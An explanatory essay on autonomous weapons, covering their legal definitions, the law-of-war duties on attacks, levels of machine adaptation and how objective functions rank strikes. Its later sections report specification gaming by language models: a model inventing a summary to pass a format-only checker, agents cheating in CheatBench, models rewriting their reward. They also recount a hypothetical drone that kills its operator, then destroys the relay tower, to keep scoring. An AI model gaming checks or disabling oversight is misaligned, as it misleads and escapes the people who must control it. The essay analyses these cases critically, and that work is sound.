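# Autonomous Weapons That Adapt to Unforeseen Circumstances: Machine Decision-Making, Human Control and the Law of War

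## Autonomous weapons and the rules an attack must meet

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war and helps people caught up in armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons as those which, after activation, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The definition appears in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, reissued with edits in 2026. To engage a target is to apply force to it. A weapon must both select and engage targets to meet the definition, which therefore excludes a missile that steers itself to a ship an officer picked out and software that recommends targets to a human staff. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the definition because it explodes under whatever presses on it.

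Autonomous weapons have been in use for decades. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Exeter law professor Aurel Sari (2026) gives the example of the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has shot at incoming missiles without operator input since 1980 and that more than twenty other states have adopted. According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. The ICRC also sees armed forces moving away from these practices as they develop swarms and build AI into targeting. A ship's gun fires within seconds of detecting a missile, at roughly the kind of object its crew expected, but a drone that searches a wide area for hours may come upon something nobody expected. Much of the outcome then depends on whether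 the drone can do anything besides match what it detects to a target profile and strike.

### A definition by capability

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. On 4 September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report by consensus. The UN's disarmament office lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The report contains elements for a possible agreement but is not a treaty. Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system.

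Sari quotes and analyses a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Such a system consists of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

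Before the adoption, the group's chair put on record how the group understood this paragraph, and his remarks appear in an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement. He also said that neither a system's main function nor its designers' purpose makes a difference, and that the group had considered proposals to include such criteria but had not adopted them. This matters for weapons that states aim at equipment. A drone built to destroy radars can also kill the people operating them, so the paragraph seems to cover it even on a mission where nobody dies. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had the same effect. Its main sentence did not mention death, and a sub-paragraph included any system that its users could employ merely to injure people or damage objects.

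People always influence the choice of targets, if only by loading a description of them. On the chair's reading of sub-paragraph (a), a system counts as autonomous if personnel name a category of targets, such as air-defence radars, and the system works out which objects in that category to hit. It does not count as autonomous if personnel have themselves determined the group of targets, such as one particular formation that they identified. Several delegations disliked that exemption. In the debate of 31 August, which the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records in another automatic transcript, Ireland called it a loophole, because an operator's assessment of even a hand-picked target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. The objection is a good one, because a column of trucks that an officer identified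 at noon may have driven off by two o'clock and other trucks may have taken its place.

Sari objects to the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required components to be functionally integrated, which excluded, for instance, a military weather station whose data a missile battery can use but does not need. The chair thought the new phrase meant the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network where different sensors feed a weapon from one moment to the next, an asset might count as part of the weapon merely because it could contribute, and states might then have to give it the legal review required for new weapons. The difference hardly arises for a self-contained drone. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. The words about loss of life were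 added to the main sentence after that paper.

### From activation to strike

Both definitions describe the same mechanism. Sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals in the surroundings. Software compares the measurements with a target profile, a generalised description of the kind of thing to hit, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. People write the profile, and Sari describes a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets.

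A commander who wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars might send a loitering weapon, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Israel's Harpy is one example. Before launch, she sets the mission parameters: the weapon may search for air-defence radars in an area ten kilometres by ten, for two hours, and strike once. The weapon's target profile describes the signals that such radars send out. Once she activates the weapon, it needs no further human act to select and strike a target. She knows what kind of object should trigger a strike, and the area and period in which the strike may happen, but not which radar the weapon will hit, at what minute, or who will be standing next to it.

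Lawyers disagree about how this gap affects her duties. The ICRC argues that each attack begins when someone activates the weapon. It reasons that the law requires humans to make the assessments and, because no human need take part after activation, they must make them beforehand. It points to the CCW's 1996 rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. On this view, the commander must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the box and at any time in the two hours, would be lawful, allowing for any changes she could reasonably foresee. The ICRC adds that nobody can do this without strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

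Sari thinks this cannot fulfil the whole duty. Attackers must verify the actual object of an attack, but at launch they have only a category of target. Part of the verification therefore has to wait until the weapon has found something, and people and machines then have to divide that part between them. Attackers also cannot weigh civilian harm until someone has verified a target.

The two views differ most over events the commander could not have foreseen. For the ICRC, much depends on whether she should have launched the weapon with such wide limits. Sari holds that a duty still applies when the weapon encounters the radar, whatever she did at launch.

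### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, regulates attacks mainly through three duties. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, states them most fully. Some states, including Turkey, have not joined it, but the ICRC considers the duties customary law, which applies without a treaty.

Distinction means that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A military radar qualifies by nature, whereas a civilian bus carrying soldiers qualifies by use and stops qualifying when it goes back to carrying civilians. The ICRC cites such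 a bus in arguing that states should restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, because a radar is much less likely than a bus to have gained civilian protection between activation and strike. A commander who targets radars has therefore chosen about the easiest kind of target to attack lawfully. People are harder to target lawfully because the law also protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and a soldier can become protected within seconds.

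Proportionality concerns the civilians whom an attack on a lawful target would harm. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Attackers must judge this beforehand, based on what they can reasonably expect, and must count indirect effects as well as the blast. Both the harm and the advantage can change, because the harm depends on who is near the radar when the drone dives and the advantage depends on the rest of the war. The ICRC's position paper gives a similar example, in which loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger air attack on the enemy's air-defence system. The attacker may then assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. Destroying one radar could therefore bring a large advantage on the night of a raid and a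 small one a week later, and the radar's signal carries no information about that difference.

Article 57 sets out the precautions attackers must take, including constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, refrain from disproportionate attacks, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, considering both military and humanitarian factors.

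The precaution in Article 57(2)(b) applies once an attack is under way. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) summarises it as a duty to cancel or suspend the attack if facts emerge that make it unlawful, namely that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the likely civilian harm is excessive. The duty arises when such a fact "becomes apparent", which presupposes someone who can notice it. A pilot who sees a school bus pull up beside the target can turn away. If an autonomous weapon has no link to its user, there may be nobody to notice the bus.

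The ICRC does not accept that this excuses the user. In its view, neither advance instructions nor a technical feature such as a deactivation mechanism is a sufficient precaution by itself. If a commander could feasibly have used another weapon that let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the rules may require her to use it instead. This softens the ICRC's claim that the assessments should all be made before activation. It still wants them finished by then, but it also wants someone to be able to stop the weapon later.

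All these duties bind people, and the states or armed groups for which they act. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a drone does neither in the legal sense. Bruun and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, treat this point as settled after ten years of intergovernmental talks, but they found no agreement on how far people may rely on machines in carrying out the duties. States seemed to agree that existing law allows a commander to use autonomous functions to inform or implement parts of her judgement. The legal experts whom SIPRI brought together in November 2022 thought that there was a limit, because some rules expressly apply to humans, accountability cannot pass to a machine, some judgements do not translate into technical indicators, and unlimited reliance would offend against the principles of humanity. They did not agree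 on where the limit lies. Calling a weapon "compliant" is shorthand for saying that its behaviour makes it possible for its user to comply.

### A radar in a hospital courtyard

Suppose the commander's weapon has been circling for seventy minutes when it detects an air-defence radar signal. The signal matches the target profile and comes from inside the search area. But the radar is in a hospital courtyard, and its crew are waving a white cloth.

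The commander anticipated neither the hospital nor the cloth. (The designers of the weapon may have thought of one or both, and so may the lawyers who reviewed it; "unforeseen" always means unforeseen by someone in particular.) The weapon is still within every limit that she set, and measured against its stored description this is simply an air-defence radar. Whatever makes the strike doubtful is missing from the description. The case raises at least these questions:

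- What should the weapon do? It could strike. It could also keep circling and watch, look for a different radar, signal its user if it has a working link, or fly away and disarm itself. The order to destroy radars in the box does not rank these.
- What should it notice? A receiver for radar signals will detect neither a hospital nor a cloth. A camera might record both, along with patients at the windows, parked ambulances, the weather and a great many other things, most of them irrelevant.
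- Which rule applies? The radar is a military objective by nature, but hospitals enjoy special protection, and there may be patients within reach of the blast. The cloth is ambiguous even among governments: by the ICRC's account Belgium and France take a white flag to express surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. And if the crew are surrendering, does that do anything for the radar?
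- Who decides? The candidates include the commander, who may be out of contact, an operator with a video feed, if there is one, and the engineers who settled months earlier what the weapon would do on a match. If only a sensor has registered the hospital, has it "become apparent" to anyone whom Article 57(2)(b) binds?

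## What it means for a weapon to adapt

Whether the commander's weapon can do anything except dive on the radar in the courtyard depends on what its engineers left to be decided after activation. With a pressure mine, that is only the moment of the explosion. With a homing missile, it also includes the flight path. A more elaborate weapon might choose among several plans, make its own plan, or even revise the rule by which it makes plans. People use the word "autonomous" for different points along this range, which causes much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons.

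### Responding and learning

In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) describes an office thermostat. He sets it to 72°F, and it adjusts the heating and air conditioning to hold that temperature. He then imagines a more advanced one that senses how warm he feels and uses machine learning to get better at sensing it, whatever he is wearing and wherever the sun falls. One day he puts on a thick sweater and the thermostat cools the room, just when he is expecting a colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat is working properly when it adjusts to the sweater, but it has no information about the colleague.

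The cleverer thermostat responds to the sweater, and over the weeks it also changes how it responds to sweaters. A device's behaviour can be written as a function, a = f(s, m), where a is the action, s is what the sensors currently register and m is whatever the device has stored in memory since it was switched on. A change in s or m can change the action while f stays the same, which already counts as adaptation, whereas learning in the field changes f itself.

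An automatic device, such as a mine, has one response to a trigger. An automated device applies rules that people wrote in advance, so different readings can produce different responses. A learning device changes its rules. "Autonomous" is harder to define, because some people define it by how much the machine can do and others by the absence of a human. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote a 2019 ICRC statement that there is no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems, and they treat autonomy as a sliding scale. They also insist that machines execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to ethics or law. On that view, a weapon "chooses" a plan only in the sense that its program's output determines which plan it carries out.

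### Five levels of adaptation

The scale becomes more useful with some marks on it. The table uses the commander's mission to illustrate five levels.

| Level | What can change after activation | What the radar weapon might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Movement towards a fixed target | The path | Correct its dive when the wind pushes it sideways |
| 2. Choice among stored plans | Which of several prepared plans it follows | Go back to circling when the radar switches off, because its program has an instruction for that case |
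| 3. Composing a new plan | The plan | Fly round the hospital, view the courtyard from the far side, then look for another radar, in a sequence that nobody wrote |
| 4. Learning in the field | The decision rule | Inspect several decoys and from then on give less weight to signals like theirs |
| 5. Changing the mission parameters | The commander's limits | Search outside the box, or add the crew's trucks to its targets |

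The difference between choosing a stored plan and composing a new one is whether the plan existed before launch. Software can follow fixed rules and still compose a new plan. A car's navigation system runs the same procedure every time, yet it may produce a route that nobody has ever written down.

A system can also reach a higher level without having the abilities described in the lower ones. Wood's cleverer thermostat learns but never composes a plan. A weapon needs no intelligence to change its mission parameters (level 5). One line of code that widened the search area whenever fuel remained would count as such a change if the commander had not authorised the wider area. The lower levels describe what a weapon can work out, whereas level 5 concerns whether the commander's limits or the weapon's own apply.

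A weapon can be at different levels in different functions. Lundgren and Wood recommend stating how autonomous a system is separately for each step of an attack. One military scheme lists these steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A drone might work out its own route around a hill but have only one possible response when something matches its target profile.

A mine falls below the lowest level because it does not move. A ship's close-in gun that corrects its aim as an incoming missile approaches is at level 1, and software that uses a stored rule to engage several missiles in order of danger brings it to level 2. An anti-radar loitering munition is also at level 2, because it searches for a radar, homes in on it, and follows prepared instructions if it finds none.

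People most often misclassify a drone with a vision model. Its software includes a neural network, a program whose many numerical settings engineers tune on labelled pictures until it can tell a tank from a tractor. If they freeze the settings before deployment, the drone does no further learning in the field. It may recognise a tank from an angle that appears in none of the pictures, but that does not amount to composing a plan, and many such drones would rank no higher than the loitering munition. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) makes the related point that a function and the technique behind it raise separate questions. A robot that uses a learning function to recognise obstacles on its path need not raise ethical concerns, while an anti-personnel mine is ethically problematic without any AI.

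Suppose that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, ran the radar weapon as an agent. It would receive the commander's order and the sensor reports as text, write out the next steps, pass them to the flight software and revise them when new reports came in. Such a weapon would compose plans (level 3), but it is less clear whether it would learn. Its numerical settings might stay frozen while its notes on the mission grew longer, so that it struck in response to a signal in the first hour but checked the same signal again before acting in the next. In the notation above, m would have changed and f would not, but the commander would have trouble telling this from a change in f. Her limits might just be more text that the model could misread. A separate program that refused any flight command leading out of the box would confine the weapon much more reliably.

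### Definitions that require adaptation

Several governments and institutions have defined autonomous weapons by their ability to adapt in some way, but they differ widely on how much adaptation they require.

The UK Ministry of Defence gave one of the most demanding definitions of autonomy in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). It defined an automated aircraft as one that follows predefined rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous aircraft is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity would be predictable, although "individual actions may not be". Such a system would need the same level of situational understanding as a human, and the ministry said that no unmanned aircraft in service or development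 had it. The ministry classed any system without that understanding as automated, however complex its rules.

This leaves a very large class of automated systems, which would probably include the language-model agent, although nobody could say beforehand what plan it would write. The ministry was too quick to assume that a system with fixed rules has predictable output. The programmers of a chess engine know every rule in it but still have to run it to find out what it will play. A commander who knows a weapon's rules can predict what it will do only if she also knows what its sensors will register and can work out the consequences, and she can do neither with a neural network.

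Five years later, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set a lower threshold for autonomy in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). It called a system automated if prescriptive rules govern it and permit no deviation. An autonomous system pursues goals and can "independently compose and select among different courses of action", using what it knows about its surroundings and itself. This definition is close to level 3 and does not require human understanding. The board thought that many military and commercial systems already had some kind of autonomous capability, though it described most of the Pentagon's robots and unmanned vehicles as remotely operated. Its forecast roughly follows the order of the levels: rule-based decisions for specific tasks were already available, generating options and learning by doing were likely in the near term, and defining goals might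 come in the long term.

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in a 2011 report on the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts, according to its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014). The 2011 report described an autonomous weapon as one that can learn, or adapt its functioning, in response to changing circumstances where it is deployed. This definition covers decades-old weapons if read loosely, because a homing missile adapts its functioning to a turning target, but it covered almost nothing at the time if read strictly. *Autonomous Weapons and IHL*, a law article that cites the 2011 report, described the ideal as a weapon that could select and engage targets in open, unstructured and changing surroundings, and stated that none could yet do so. By 2014 the ICRC was noting that existing autonomous robots had little capacity to adapt to unexpected changes and could not work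 outside simple environments. It had also begun to define autonomous weapons by their "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets, and its present definition comes from that approach.

France divides the range in two. It reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons that could, outside any chain of command, set their own objectives or change their programme or mission framework without human approval. Partially autonomous weapons may identify and engage targets within a framework that a commander has set. The radar weapon is therefore partially autonomous, and full autonomy begins around levels 4 and 5. According to SIPRI, a French-German proposal inspired the GGE's chair to suggest the same division in 2021. In 2022, France and six other European states put forward a joint working paper, which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, included in *Proposals Related to Emerging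 Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The seven states wanted to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest. Defining "fully autonomous" narrowly does less harm here than it did in Britain, because weapons outside the definition would still be regulated.

China's definition requires a weapon to be lethal, operate without any human involvement, be impossible to stop, have indiscriminate effects, and evolve. *China's position on autonomous weapons* explains that a device evolves if it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions "in a way that exceeds human expectations". This is learning in the field (level 4) with the added condition that the result surprises people, so a weapon that learned only what its makers expected would seem not to qualify. The article describes the threshold as extremely high.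 The Chinese delegates interviewed for it did not think the definition was narrow, because they expected technology to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

### Too narrow or too broad

Critics of a demanding definition argue that it lets governments renounce weapons nobody can build while developing the ones they can. The British campaign group Article 36 made this argument about the UK's definition in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, which called the definition futuristic and said it left weapons "already on the cusp of development" out of the discussion. Lundgren and Wood suspect the same motive. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence repeated its definition and, on the next page of the document, stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to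 develop any.

The ministry did make some concessions. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed signs of flexibility in a new concept note and attributed much of this to pressure from the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence. A 2022 doctrine publication then softened the definition.

The objection applies most strongly to Britain and China. It applies less to the Defense Science Board, because route-planning software does compose modest courses of action, and less still to France, which has a second category for existing weapons.

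Functional definitions avoid the problem because they depend only on whether a human selects and engages the target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons uses one. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, observes that this definition centres on the operator's role rather than the weapon's technological sophistication. The choice of definition changes how Israel's Harpy is classified. Its manufacturer calls it fully autonomous, and some analysts using a functional definition agree. The British doctrine of 2011 would have classed its behaviour as automated, and France would call it partially autonomous. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a munition as fully autonomous while a government truthfully says that its renunciation of "fully autonomous weapons" does not cover it.

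Critics usually object that functional definitions cover too much. Lundgren and Wood give the examples of anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines, as well as combat dogs, which select and engage targets without further input, and even chatbots that pick out foreign civilians and post messages to them. The dogs and chatbots are weaker examples, because a chatbot applies no force to anyone and Lundgren and Wood themselves exclude dogs by adding the word "machine-based". They also consider paragraph 25 of the GGE's report too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

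The ICRC is comfortable including mines in its functional definition, as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Armed forces used mines with so few restrictions, and such consequences for civilians, that states wrote treaties against them. Mines do not adapt, and they harm civilians because nobody is there to judge who is stepping on them. A definition that required adaptation would therefore leave out one of the best-documented dangers of autonomous weapons. But a functional definition does not distinguish a mine from a gun that protects a ship's crew, so a further rule has to separate them.

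Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition to which people can add the level of autonomy, the function, the kind of target, and whether the weapon learns, as a particular discussion requires. They oppose including learning in the base definition because they think a weapon that rewrites its own program could not pass the required testing, so the definition would settle the legal argument in advance. They direct this criticism at the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which is partly unfair. Taddeo and Blanchard require only that a weapon can change its internal states in pursuit of a goal, as any guided missile can. They say that it "may also" be able to change its transition rules, which take it from one state to the next.

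Conn and colleagues would go further and stop treating autonomous weapons as a class. They propose a public database of individual capabilities, such as facial recognition, listing the uses, programming techniques and known risks of each. Developers would keep a fuller, probably confidential, record for every system, including how its capabilities interact. This would help engineers more than diplomats, who still need to define which weapons a treaty covers. The functional definition seems better for that purpose, and the rules that follow it can address adaptation. The ICRC's proposals take this approach. Its definition covers both mines and learning weapons, but it treats learning after activation as a particular reason why a weapon may be unlawful.

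### Unforeseen by whom

A commander may know about a circumstance that the weapon's designers did not expect, and this matters because she may be able to plan for it. Suppose the designers wrote the radar weapon's target profile from recordings of enemy radars, and a civilian airport later installs a weather radar with very similar pulses. The designers did not foresee this, so the weapon contains no instruction for it. But if the commander knows about the airport, and someone has told her what the weapon would mistake for a target, she can draw the box to exclude the airport.

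The legal reviewers may not have considered something the designers knew. Suppose they reviewed the weapon for use against radar sites in open country, and the army now sends it against radars on the roofs of apartment blocks. The designers had flown it over a city and found that its navigation drifts between tall buildings. This is in the test records, but the reviewers never considered how it could affect the people living in the apartments. A software update after the review could leave a similar gap.

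The user did not foresee the hospital courtyard because her map shows a warehouse there. The designers may still have stored a plan for hospitals, perhaps because the reviewers insisted on it. In the ICRC's view, her surprise does not excuse her if a newer map would have shown the hospital.

In each of these cases, the surprise comes from the surroundings, but it can also come from the weapon. The ICRC warns that an opaque system may prevent people from understanding or predicting its output during the legal review, during use, or both. A system that learns after an attack has begun may apply force in circumstances and ways that the user did not foresee. Even without learning, a weapon that makes its own plans could follow the commander's order exactly but in a way that appalls her, for instance by flying low over a school to hide from radar.

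How much a weapon needs to adapt depends on who failed to foresee the event. If only the commander did, a stored plan may be enough, because the designers could have prepared one. If the designers also failed to foresee it, they cannot have written a specific plan for it, so the weapon must either compose one or fall back on a general instruction such as "if in doubt, break off and disarm". Such an instruction can cover events that nobody imagined, but it works only if something on board detects a reason for doubt, which a radar receiver alone would not do over the courtyard.

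## How a machine picks the best action, and best by what measure

If a weapon has no stored plan for a hospital courtyard, its software needs a way to rank its possible actions there. Engineers usually supply an objective function, which gives each possible outcome a numerical score. The software then picks the action with the highest average score. Nobody has to write an instruction to fly around the hospital, because the weapon will do so whenever that option scores highest.

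### Estimate, predict, score, choose

The procedure begins with an estimate of the state of the world. The weapon has only its sensor readings and its memory to go on, so the estimate consists of probabilities: perhaps a 90% chance that the object below is a lawful target and a 10% chance that it is not. The software then predicts what each action might lead to, again with probabilities, because a dive can miss and a radar truck can drive off. It scores every outcome, multiplies each score by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results. The total is the expected value of the action:

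EV(a) = Σ P(w | s, m) × P(o | w, a) × U(o)

As before, a is an action, s the current sensor readings and m the weapon's memory. P(w | s, m) is the probability, given those readings and that memory, that the world is in state w. P(o | w, a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome o in that state. U(o) is the objective function's score for the outcome, and Σ means adding up the products for every combination of state and outcome. The software takes the action with the largest total and repeats the calculation when new readings come in.

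Both probabilities are estimates of facts, and better sensors or more testing can improve them. But sensors can't measure U, so someone has to decide how good it is to destroy a radar and how bad it is to kill a patient, and put both on one scale. Averaging also gives rare disasters little weight. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an outcome scored at −100 lowers an action's total by one point, the same as a certain loss of fuel scored at −1.

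### Search, reinforcement learning and language models

A search program carries out these steps explicitly during the mission. It uses a model of the world to predict the results of each sequence of actions, then scores the situation at the end of each sequence. With five options at every step, a weapon searching ten steps ahead would face nearly ten million sequences, so such programs drop unpromising sequences early. Armed forces also use computers to explore simulated wars on a very large scale. Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a report on a 2023 conference in London, describes a project that paired AI with a professional wargame to find the most efficient mix of forces. A manager at the company behind the game said the AI had explored "200 quadrillion game states".

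Reinforcement learning does most of its computation before launch. A program tries out actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its settings so that it takes well-rewarded actions more often. Some versions learn a table or a neural network that gives Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. In flight, the weapon takes the action with the highest Q. It doesn't need to predict outcomes then, because training has already combined the predictions and the scores in the settings. The designers can still read the reward they used in training, but the finished network contains no separate number for the penalty for a mistake, so they would normally have to retrain it to change that penalty.

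A language model plans in words. It can list possible actions, describe the likely result of each and name the one it will take, without computing an expected value. Developers can make it state probabilities, or have a separate program score its plans. Otherwise its ranking of the actions comes from its training, first on large amounts of text and then usually on human ratings and on tasks with rewards. If the commander's order includes the sentence "avoid harm to civilians", that sentence will have some weight in the choice, but engineers can only estimate how much by running the model through many test cases.

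### The price of a wrongful hit

Suppose the radar weapon estimates a 0.9 probability that an object it has found is a lawful target. In arbitrary units, a correct hit is worth 10 and a wrongful hit is worth −L, where L is a number that somebody has to supply. Striking now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × L = 9 − 0.1L.

The weapon could also wait until the object's status is certain. It would then never make a wrongful hit, but the target would escape 40% of the time. Waiting therefore gains anything only if the object is a lawful target and is still there at the end, so its expected value is 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4. The two options have the same expected value when L is 36.

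| L, the cost of a wrongful hit | Value of striking now | Value of waiting | What the weapon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 9 | 5.4 | Strikes |
| 20 | 7 | 5.4 | Strikes |
| 36 | 5.4 | 5.4 | Either |
| 100 | −1 | 5.4 | Waits |

The sensors, software and evidence are the same in every row. At the break-even point, a wrongful hit counts as 3.6 times as bad as a correct hit is good, but the law of war does not set this ratio. Whoever chose L therefore fixed the trade-off between destroying radars and risking unlawful strikes before the weapon took off. That could be the commander, if L is one of the mission parameters she sets, or just as easily an engineer who picked a round number two years earlier. If nobody considered L and the score counts only correct hits, L is zero and the weapon strikes.

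Choosing a sensible L is harder than it looks from the table, because the same L leads to different behaviour when other numbers change. Suppose the designers set L at 50, so that the weapon waits. On the night of a big air raid, destroying the radar might be worth 20 instead of 10. Striking now would then be worth 18 − 5 = 13 and waiting 10.8, so the weapon would strike, even though the chance of hitting something it should not is still one in ten. This shift is somewhat defensible for proportionality, where military advantage counts, but much harder to defend for distinction, since no advantage makes it lawful to aim at civilians.

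Fuel has a similar effect. Over the courtyard on an ordinary day, with L at 50, striking is worth 4 and waiting 5.4, so the weapon waits. When it is nearly out of fuel, it can no longer wait and must choose between striking for 4 and going home for 0. It strikes, although its information about the target has not changed. To make it go home instead, a designer would have to set L above 90.

A high L also does little good if the weapon is overconfident. A receiver that detects only radar pulses might put the probability of a lawful target at 0.999, because the pulses match and nothing on board registers the hospital. The break-even L is then 3,996. Even a designer who counted a wrongful hit as badly as the loss of a hundred correct ones, with L at 1,000, would get a strike. (Such estimates also tend to be less reliable in unfamiliar situations.)

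A single value of L is also too crude, because hitting an abandoned truck by mistake is not as bad as hitting a full hospital ward. If the weapon hits a radar that is a lawful target and patients beside it die, this example does not count their deaths as a wrongful hit at all. The designers would have to add another term for those deaths, and more terms for anything else they thought of.

### High scores by unintended means

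*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming, also called reward hacking, as an action that scores highly on the evaluation function but that the model's developers or users did not intend. The paper records a clear case with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic. The model had to complete a set of small tasks, including summarising an article, but the file for that task was empty. The instructions mentioned that a program would check loosely whether every task had an answer in the right format. The model read the program, found that it tested only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article.

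A score for the radar weapon could fail in the same way. The designers want it to destroy radars, but destruction is hard to confirm from the air, so they might reward it when the signal stops. The signal also stops if the crew notice a drone overhead and switch the radar off. A weapon trained on that reward could learn to fly where crews will see it, which would temporarily blind the air defences without destroying any radars.

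All the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed their tasks at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. In one setting, a model that had missed its sales quota could reach it by logging invalid sales. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Giving a model more room to reason before it answered raised the rate slightly on average, but results varied across settings, so more reasoning does not reliably reduce gaming.

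More recent models show the same behaviour. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave nine AI agents difficult assignments and planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Because the opportunities were planted, these scores do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They also depend on how the instructions are worded. In a chess task, changing one sentence sharply reduced cheating.

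*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more cautious, rating the evidence on reward hacking as a consistent but weak positive signal on the basis of two earlier studies. In one, models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward function, but in fewer than 1% of trials and after training that might never occur naturally. The later tests make it hard to regard gaming in general as rare. However, none of this research involved weapons, and it provides little evidence about how often a weapon's software would behave this way.

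### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of a weapon gaming its score is hypothetical. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at the 2023 conference in London. As Robinson and Bridgewater first reported it, a drone in a simulation earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final say over each strike. The operator sometimes refused, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

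The story spread quickly, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody would need to run the experiment to realise the outcome was plausible.

Arithmetic can check the thought experiment. Suppose each site is worth 10 points and the operator refuses three strikes out of ten. Over ten sites, the drone earns 70 points with the operator in place and 100 without, so killing the operator gains it 30 points. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator makes that a bad option, but destroying the tower still gains 30 points because the trainers set no penalty for that.

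For Hamilton's outcome to occur, the designers must have made three strange choices. They gave the drone full points for striking sites that the operator had told it to leave alone, they let it fire at its own side, and they treated silence as permission. If the drone had needed a positive "go" for each strike, destroying the tower would have ended its strikes and its points. The outcome is plausible for a badly designed system, and changing any one of these choices would have prevented it.

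### Hard constraints

The simplest way to enforce important limits is to make them hard constraints rather than part of the score. A hard constraint removes forbidden actions before the software scores the rest. A weapon constrained to stay inside its search area picks the best action available there, however many radars are outside. Hard constraints work well for anything the weapon can measure reliably, such as its position, the time, the number of strikes so far, or whether it has received a valid "go", especially if a separate program enforces the constraint.

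A constraint never to hit a protected object is different, because the weapon can only estimate the probability that an object is protected. If the rule required certainty, the weapon would never strike. The designers would therefore have to choose another number in advance, a threshold such as a 95% probability that the target is lawful. In the radar example, waiting whenever the probability is below 95% leads to the same decisions as setting L at 76. The threshold has an advantage over a fixed L, because the required probability doesn't fall when the target becomes more valuable. But many legal rules are harder to express as a number than this one.

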